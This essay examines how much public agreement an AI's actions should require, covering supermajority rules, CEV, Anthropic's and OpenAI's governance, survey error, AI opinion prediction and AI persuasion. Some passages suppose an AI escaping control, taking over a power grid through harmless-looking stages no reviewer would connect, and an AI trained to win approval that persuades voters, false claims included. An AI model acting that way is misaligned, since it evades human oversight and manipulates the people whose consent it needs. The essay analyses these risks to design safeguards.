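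This works for risks that fall only on the objectors, but an AI that escaped human control would harm its supporters too. People who vote against building it may want the same things as those who vote for it, but think the danger is greater. In that case the vote is more like an estimate of the risk than a count of winners and losers. Rousseau thought of all voting this way. In his account, voters judge whether a law fits the common interest, and those who lose the vote were mistaken.

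When voters are estimating a risk, a large majority is good evidence only if they know something about it and form their opinions separately. If ninety million people have all read the same reassuring report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. For this kind of danger, a separate check by people who can investigate it is probably more useful than raising the threshold from 90% to 95%.

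### When doing nothing is dangerous

The schedule allows thresholds below one half. Suppose an outbreak threatens one city and an AI could contain it by closing the country's airports for a week. If each resident would gain 1,000 times as much as each delayed traveller would lose, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the AI could go ahead with the support of one person in a thousand.

Many people would accept that result, since delaying a crowd to save a life seems right. But the vote would hardly matter, because the AI's estimate of the gains and losses would have settled the question. Requiring at least a simple majority would keep the decision with the voters, but they might refuse to rescue a city few of them live in.

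Rousseau's lower threshold for urgent decisions is safest when people can undo the action. With a bare majority's approval, an AI might close airports for two weeks, after which the closure would end unless it met the usual threshold. Someone who invented an emergency would gain only those two weeks. A bare majority should not be enough for an irreversible action, such as releasing a second virus that spreads immunity, however urgent the case. If nothing reversible would work and there is no time to get broad agreement, every available rule is bad unless people approved the response in advance.

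### Large plans in small steps

A sliding scale gives the people behind a plan a reason to divide it. Suppose actions costing each objector less than $1,000 need a simple majority and more expensive ones need 90%. A plan that would cost each objector $5,000 could pass as six smaller steps, each with 51% support. Public purchasing has the same weakness, and European Union law forbids authorities to split a contract just to avoid the rules for large ones.

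A threshold based on the ratio of losses to gains is harder to evade, because cutting a plan into equal pieces leaves the ratio unchanged. But a plan cut into unequal pieces can still evade it. Suppose an AI takes over a country's electricity grid in ten stages, and the early ones lower bills and threaten nobody. By the ninth stage, the old control rooms have closed and their engineers have retired. Going back would be very expensive, so completing the takeover looks worthwhile even to people who would have rejected the whole plan at the start.

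Voters could protect themselves by judging the whole foreseeable plan before it begins and keeping the right to stop it at each stage. But someone would still have to recognise that several proposals belong to one plan. A very capable AI might find a sequence of harmless-looking steps that no human reviewer would connect.

### Who decides how serious a decision is?

Since 1945, the United Nations Charter has required two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly for "important questions", such as admitting or expelling a member, and a simple majority for others. The Assembly can add new categories of important questions by simple majority. In 1961, it used this power to declare that any change in who represented China was an important question. A 1970 motion to seat the Beijing government therefore failed despite a majority of 51 to 49. A year later, the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against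 treating the matter as important, then seated Beijing by 76 votes to 35, which would also have met the two-thirds threshold.

Whoever classifies a decision's stakes can thus settle it before the main vote. If a simple majority can declare any question ordinary, a supermajority rule gives no protection against that majority. If any one person can declare a question grave, each person gains considerable power to delay decisions, though not a full veto.

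Another possibility is to let a modest minority raise the threshold. In the malaria region, five million people might be able to demand that a proposal meet a 90% threshold instead of a simple majority. They could not block it alone, since that would take slightly more than ten million, so they would have to persuade others that the danger was real. For this to work, demanding the higher threshold must take fewer people than blocking a proposal under it. If the demand took 20 million people, a group of 15 million could not invoke the 90% rule, even though it could block the proposal under that rule.

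Fixing the categories in advance avoids some quarrels, because people can agree more easily on how to treat "changes to a wild species" before they know which change an AI will propose. But a powerful AI will also propose actions that fit no category. Putting every unlisted action in the strictest class would delay many harmless inventions. It might be reasonable to do this only for unlisted actions that people could not reverse.

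### A lower bar for stopping than for starting

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it should be easier to counter an agreement than to create one. This matters most when the AI extrapolates so far that people today can't follow its reasoning. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That chance may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Eating too little cheesecake for a while would be a small mistake that people could correct later.

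The idea relies on a clear difference between stopping and starting. Using a gene drive to end malaria stops a disease but also releases a new kind of mosquito, and supporters will naturally describe it as stopping the disease. CEV's emphasis on narrowness helps a little, because a gene drive makes one quite specific change. It would also help to count an action as stopping only if it returns the AI to inaction without leaving people worse off than before the AI began, which would exclude switching off a system that is running a hospital full of patients.

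With actual votes, using the same threshold to start and to continue a programme could make an AI unstable. If the threshold is 90% and support drifts between 88% and 92%, the AI would keep switching the programme on and off. People could instead require 90% support to start a programme and let 25% stop it, so that small shifts in support had no effect. But a bloc of 25 million people in the malaria region could still demand favours in return for not stopping a useful programme.

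A temporary pause is less open to this kind of blackmail. For example, 5% of the population might be able to suspend a programme once, for a month, while everybody reconsiders the evidence. A month's delay would do little harm to a new reservoir project but a great deal to a vaccination campaign during an epidemic, so the length of the pause should depend on what people lose by waiting.

Making it easy to stop an AI only partly answers the complaint that high thresholds trap people in bad arrangements. Residents of a neglected region might be numerous enough to stop an AI's medical programme, but a better programme would count as a new action and need 90% approval again.

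### Should changing the rules need the most agreement?

On Rousseau's scale, a change to the voting rule should require near unanimity, since it affects every later decision. A majority that could easily change the rule might lower the threshold to 51% and then pass whatever it wanted.

While still working on the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky developed the opposite worry, that CEV would be stuck with the programmers' first version. He realised that he had confused two uses of CEV. He had been treating it as a permanent system, where demanding broad agreement for large changes seemed sensible, but it was also a starting procedure, meant mainly to find out what people would want to replace it with. In a starting procedure, the sliding scale would make the programmers' largest mistakes the hardest to correct, because people might need "unrealistic unanimity" to move to something better.

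He therefore suggested that a "sufficiently strong win" should be able to rewrite the procedure completely, without a compromise between the old version and the new. He gave no figure for how strong the win must be. He left the original scale in the essay as a possible feature of the permanent system, and warned that he might abandon the whole idea within a year.

Even if coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is used to decide how much agreement to require, the programmers must choose the first threshold, because CEV needs one to reach that decision. If they set it too high, the AI may never act, even to lower the threshold, and if they set it too low, the first large bloc can set the rules for everyone else.

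One response is to make the rules easy to change while the AI is weak and harder to change as it becomes more powerful. This gives people time to find mistakes before they can do much harm. But if the AI improves faster than people learn, the rules would become hard to change while they still contained errors nobody had noticed.

### Rising thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic included a rising threshold in the design of its own governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an experiment that should be hard to undo but possible to correct. Stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. The required supermajority would increase as the Trust gained power, partly because the company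 would have had time to learn and partly because "the stakes will become higher". The description gives no percentages.

The company's charter did give percentages. Under the 2024 version, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers with either a high share of all votes together or a lower share within each of several groups.

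| Who had to agree | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voting stock together | 75% | 85% |
| *or* founders' voting stock, and | Majority | 75% |
| the earliest preferred stock (Series A), and | Majority | 50% |
| other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

Before November 2025, three simple majorities were therefore enough, which most readers would not call a large supermajority. AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic's public description was odd and misleading if it referred to this clause, but acknowledged that it might refer to the separate trust agreement. A change to the charter also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, or four of the five directors. Once the Trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

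The increase depended on a date and not on any measure of what AI could do. This avoids arguments about who judges how high the stakes are, but the increase would have taken effect in November 2025 whether or not AI had become more dangerous.

Those figures describe an older charter. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the charter in force that October that let other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic went public in November. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders would receive 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that this is enough to choose three of the seven directors, while the Trust elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,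 reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the change in who has to agree matters more than a change in the percentage required.

The possibility of an override may make such a body more durable. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried expects trustees to avoid pushing investors too far if a supermajority can remove them. Fried contrasts this with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors were hard to remove and had an almost unbreakable veto against its owner, Unilever. In 2021 they decided to end the licence of the company's Israeli partner, but Unilever overrode them and gave the partner the right to sell the ice cream there permanently.

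OpenAI separates decisions by subject. In the structure it adopted in October 2025, a committee of its nonprofit foundation can veto decisions related to safety, Gioino reports. Safety decisions therefore need an additional body's consent rather than a larger majority within one body. Fried doubts that this will restrain the company much, since nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In 2023, an earlier board used its full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reversed the decision when nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave.

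Neither company's rules give a vote to the people its AI would affect. An 85% threshold could stop a small group of shareholders from weakening the Trust, but 85% of shareholders may all profit from the same dangerous product.

### Treaties and public statements

A treaty could in principle represent far more people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with those two countries as its first members and room for other powerful states later. The proposal favours requiring few parties to agree to a change, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Yudkowsky also worried about rules that are too hard to change. But the two governments represent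 only about a fifth of humanity, and neither would have to consult its own citizens.

The proposed controls become stricter as the stakes rise. The coalition would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are based on the size of the training run, not the share of people who consent to it.

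Scher and colleagues acknowledge that grading is difficult even with a quantity as measurable as computation. Nobody knows how much of it would produce a dangerous system, and the amount needed keeps falling as algorithms improve. They recommend starting with low limits, because setting them too high could be disastrous, and letting the parties revise them later. They would also ban unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. That should make it harder to hide prohibited training, including by splitting it among many small sites.

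The best-known call for public consent to a specific AI decision is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence and lift the ban only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in".

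Keeping these conditions separate makes sense. Scientists can better judge whether such a system would escape control, but their agreement would not show that other people want to live with it, and a large popular majority might be wrong about the danger. Either group could keep the ban in place by withholding its agreement.

The statement sets no number for either condition. It also leaves open which scientists count, and whether the public means the citizens of one country or everyone on Earth. Vague wording may have helped the organisers recruit people as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but it would cause trouble as soon as someone claimed the conditions had been met.

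In an American poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently by counting everyone outside that 5% as an opponent. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the institute had asked humanity, although the poll covered only the United States.

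If a ban counts as stopping something, 64% support is ample under any rule that makes stopping easier than starting. If it counts as a new global policy that needs two thirds, 64% falls just short. It would also be unclear how much support was needed to lift the ban later, because "strong public buy-in" could mean 55% in a single poll or 95% over ten years.

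## How could anyone tell that enough people agree?

An exact threshold such as 95% can be almost as hard to check as a phrase like "strong public buy-in", because someone has to ask a great many people a question and record nearly all of their answers accurately.

### A few wrong answers can sink a popular plan

Suppose 99 million of the malaria region's 100 million people want the gene-drive release, but the system records 5% of answers wrongly, at random. It counts 4.95 million supporters as opponents and only 50,000 opponents as supporters, because there are far fewer opponents to miscount. Measured support falls to 94.1%, so the release fails under a 95% rule despite having 99% support.

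If the true share in favour is *s* and a fraction *e* of answers are wrong, the measured share is *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*.

| True share in favour | Measured, 1% of answers wrong | Measured, 5% wrong | Measured, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.8% | 59% | 58% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 86% | 82% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A 5% error rate in recording votes would rarely change the result under simple majority rule, but it would prevent a vote from meeting a 96% threshold even if everyone were in favour.

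If the error rate *e* is known, the measured share can be corrected by subtracting *e* and dividing by 1 − 2*e*. With a measured share of 94.1% and an error rate of 5%, this gives the true figure of 99%. Wrongly assuming an error rate of 4% gives about 98%, and assuming 6% gives slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. Each point of error in the assumed rate shifts the answer by about a point, so proving 99% support requires knowing the error rate to a fraction of a point. Estimating a 5% error rate to within half a point would take about 7,300 checks on people whose real opinions were already known.

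Survey error rates of several per cent are common. In a 2013 survey by Public Policy Polling, 4% of American voters said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked members of online opt-in panels whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. A few of the 4% may have been sincere, but most of those who claimed a submarine licence were presumably joking or answering carelessly.

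The wording of the question affects how much careless respondents distort the result. Suppose true support is 94% and 5% of respondents say yes to anything. If the question is "Do you agree to the release?", measured support is 94.3%. If it is "Do you object to the release?", those 5% count as objectors and measured support falls to 89.3%, which is below a 90% threshold.

Asking a random sample would be much cheaper than asking everyone. If 1,000 randomly chosen people all agree, and their answers are accurate, it is fairly safe to conclude that no more than about 0.3% of the population disagrees. But 0.3% of the world's eight billion people is 24 million. A sample of 1,000 would include, on average, two members of a group of 16 million, and about one sample in seven would include none. A sample can therefore establish that a 99% threshold has been met but miss the one group that the plan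 would ruin.

### Agreeing on a word

Even accurate answers can exaggerate agreement if people understand the question differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people from 75 countries described the AI they wanted. Of these, 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%.

People meant several things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and leave the judgment to them. Others wanted the consensus of experts, or claims that had passed peer review. A few wanted facts that they thought political correctness was hiding. These wishes conflict whenever experts agree on something that many other people dispute.

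Suppose the AI in the malaria region has to tell residents about the risks of the gene drive, and everyone agrees that it should be truthful. A third of them want a summary from the national academy of sciences, a third want that summary alongside the campaigners' claims, and a third want whatever the officials are leaving out. No message has the support of more than a third of residents, even though they all support truthfulness.

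The 49% also depends on the question's format. Respondents described their ideal AI in a few sentences, so the survey counted only those who thought of truthfulness unprompted. Open questions like this one understate agreement. Nearly everybody would probably have said yes if asked "Should an AI be truthful?", but a yes-or-no question about a pleasant word makes agreement look larger than it is.

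Open answers also need somebody to interpret them. When two people independently sorted a tenth of these answers into categories, their agreement scored 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a language model and a human was similar, at 0.55. The two people disagreed partly because each had a consistent but different idea of what a category such as helpfulness covered. An AI that inferred consent from what people write would face the same ambiguity, as well as any careless answers.

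Small changes in wording can change how many people appear to agree, even on a concrete question. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them. Whether agreement reached a threshold between those figures, such as 60%, would have depended on which wording was used.

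Researchers can also create consensus by discarding disagreement. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* criticises developers for filtering out training examples on which people disagree, which teaches models that people agree when they don't. A pollster who asked about 100 possible rules and kept the 20 most popular would get a charter that nearly everybody supported, but it might omit every question that people disagreed about.

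One remedy is to ask voters about cases as well as principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who work out what a rule means by applying it to one case after another. Voters could do some of this in advance if they were shown each principle with a dozen decisions it would lead to. Support would almost certainly fall, but voters would better understand what they were supporting.

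### What public-input projects counted as agreement

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, hateful or impossible to understand, which left 275.

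Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores only 0.38, even if the first group is twice as large, which makes overall support 77%.

Statements needed a score of about 0.72, which two groups can reach with 85% support each. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed. Anthropic's own list of principles contained 95 distinct ideas, and Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, mainly so that the training would work and the two resulting models would be comparable. The cut-off was therefore not based on how much agreement a rule for AI ought to have. If Anthropic's list had been shorter, the public's proposals would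 have needed more support.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With four groups instead of two, 85% support in each gives a score of 0.52, which would have failed. The estimates were also rough because each person voted on only about 34 statements. A surviving statement received at most 139 votes on average, about 50 of them from the smaller group, and a figure of 85% based on 50 people can easily be wrong by ten points.

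The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about equally capable. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether it followed the principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between them. The participants had therefore agreed on a list of rules but not on how to apply them.

Critics have also asked who the public was. The organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain that the project included only Americans. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that training a model on written principles is only a way of installing rules, whether the rules come from a few experts or from everyone affected. They warn that some procedures are "democratic in name only".

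OpenAI tried a different method two years later. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

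That 80% doesn't mean that 80% of people accepted the Model Spec, because each person might have agreed with only four fifths of it. OpenAI also set no threshold for changing the document. Researchers used an AI model to help turn the disagreements into proposals, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

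Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a fixed rule to far more decisions. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so even a thousand positive ratings from one political camp are not enough. The software attributes each rating to how generous the rater generally is, how well the note fits the rater's point of view, and how helpful the note is to people in general. Only the last counts towards publication, and it has to reach about 0.4 on the software's scale.

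Community Notes had about 133,000 contributors by November 2023, but few of their notes are published. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that 209 did not show a note to all users. The rule is hardest to satisfy on divisive subjects, where a correction may matter most, and the misleading post stays up while the raters disagree.

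Also requiring some support within each group could strengthen an ordinary threshold. In the earlier dam example, the two million river people could then block the plan, but only if the software recognised them as a group. Software that looks for the main division in a population of 100 million would probably put them in one of two large camps, where hardly anyone would notice that they all voted no.

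### Can an AI predict who would agree?

Using an AI to predict people's answers avoids the problems of careless clicks and missing replies. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested two language models on Americans who had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Given a voter's ideology, age, race and a few other facts, the models predicted the voter's choice correctly about 85% of the time. For some demographic groups, however, the predicted vote share was off by 10 percentage points or more.

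Asking a model the same question repeatedly did not help, since it kept making the same mistake. Telling it to be fair could double a group's error. Removing gender from the profiles reduced the largest error for men or women by 22% in one model and 42% in the other, but removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. A developer can't tell in advance which facts about people will make the predictions fairer.

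Presidential votes are also unusually easy to predict, because there are only two options and ideology nearly determines the choice. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used years of survey answers from Dutch people to predict their later answers on a wide range of subjects. The best system was right about 54% of the time, compared with 48% for a model given no information about the person. Accuracy hardly differed by age or gender, but it was lowest for people with unusual opinions and for questions that divided people.

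Other tests had results in between. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that specially trained models correctly predicted which of two policies a person preferred 70–77% of the time. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party to each of 6,022 German voters based on their policy views. Its recommendation matched that of a model built by experts for just under 70% of them.

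Giving models more information about a person might help them predict that person's answers, but the evidence conflicts. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier findings that models predict majority groups better than minorities, and that more personal context reduces this bias. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models given detailed data about a person were no more accurate than models given only basic demographic facts. The average predicted answer differed from the average human answer on 105 of 164 measures, and the predictions varied less from person to person than the real answers did.

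That lack of variation is dangerous when the threshold is high. If 94% of people agree, a model that predicts "yes" for everybody is right 94% of the time, but it reports 100% support, which would satisfy even a unanimity rule. On the island where 60 of 4,000 residents refuse the vaccine, the same model would be 98.5% accurate and would wrongly count all 60 as consenting. A model should therefore be judged mainly by how many objectors it identifies, not by its overall accuracy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error can come from guessing close to the population average.

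Surveys therefore tend to overstate opposition, because random errors record some supporters as objectors, and this can block a popular action. Predictions that lean towards the typical answer tend to miss real objectors, which can let an unpopular action through.

Developers can test predictions by asking a random sample of people for their real answers. For a single large decision such as the gene drive, that sample would already show whether support was high enough, so the predictions would add little. Predictions are more useful for the thousands of small decisions that nobody has time to vote on, and developers can spot-check a few of those. When a right requires a person's consent, that person must answer. Coherent extrapolated volition is harder to check, because nobody can give the answer they would have given if they had known more and thought for longer.

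### Agreement that the AI has talked people into

In the original mosquito example, support rose from 83 million to 94 million after a year of better trial data and debate. An AI could also try to raise support by talking to opponents one at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in nearly 19,000 text conversations, most about British policy questions. The AI changed people's views more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. It also changed opinions more than professional canvassers did, and raised more money for charity.

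Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. If the AI had the same success with the 17 million opponents of the mosquito release, about 8.2 million would change sides. Support would rise from 83% to 91%, enough to pass a 90% threshold. With human persuaders, it would reach only 87–89%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since the volunteers were paid to have the conversation and their survey answers committed them to nothing. Reaching 99% would be much harder, because the AI would have to convert 16 million of the 17 million.

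Most of the change was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the converts in the malaria region changed their minds back at the same rate, only about 1.2 million would remain and support would return to roughly 84%, but by then the mosquitoes would have spread everywhere.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its messages were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. People may also resist an AI less than they would a human. *From People to Prompts*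 (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind.

Covert persuasion looks far weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that subtly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

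*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Most people ignore most political messages, however good they are.

A request for consent might be an exception. An AI that needs an answer from each of 100 million people has a reason to contact all of them, and many will have questions. Answering those questions is much more like the open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points than like a remark made during a chat about recipes. Even the covert effect could decide a close case, since one percentage point of the malaria region is a million people.

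Discounting every opinion that an AI has changed would be a mistake. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A farmer who drops an objection after the AI shows good evidence that the gene drive can't spread to bees is giving better-informed consent. But bad evidence could convince the farmer just as well, and the vote count would be the same.

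### What would make the count worth trusting?

The AI proposing an action should not also ask the question, answer people's doubts and count the replies. If its developers trained it to get plans approved, it has a conflict of interest like that of the Horizon Towers sale committee. An independent body could write the question, test whether different wordings change the result, and give opponents an equally capable AI to argue their side. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests a deliberative council with expert advisers to decide how much weight each group's preferences get, and the same council could settle the question's wording.

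People also need a way to correct the record. If everyone could look up their own answer, the 4.95 million supporters wrongly recorded as opponents could fix the mistake. Asking only the recorded opponents to confirm their answers would take less work, but it would pressure the people who had refused and miss the 50,000 opponents wrongly recorded as supporters. Answers should be hidden from everyone else so that no government or employer can punish people for refusing.

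Several limits on AI persuasion have some experimental support. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people an AI intended to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 issues tested, whereas a simple label did little. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as well as weaken it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to mislead people, and later corrections reversed the damage. Such an instruction is weak protection if the developer wants the vote to pass, so somebody else would have to check what the AI was telling people. Limiting the AI to human writing speed would remove its measured advantage over trained debaters, but it could still talk to millions of people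 at once.

Counting errors call for a margin of safety, and its direction should depend on the consequences of a mistake. For an irreversible action, the AI could proceed only if support still met the threshold under the least favourable plausible error rate. If 94.1% of recorded answers were in favour and the error rate was between 4% and 6%, the AI could claim 98% support but not 99%. When delay would kill people and the action is easy to undo, accepting the best estimate might make more sense.

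A second count several months later would show whether the agreement had lasted. It would filter out most of the support that came from a single persuasive conversation, and it would give opponents time to answer claims that turned out to be false. People could die because of the delay, but if the safety trials take that long anyway, the first count could come before them and the second after, when people would also know the results.
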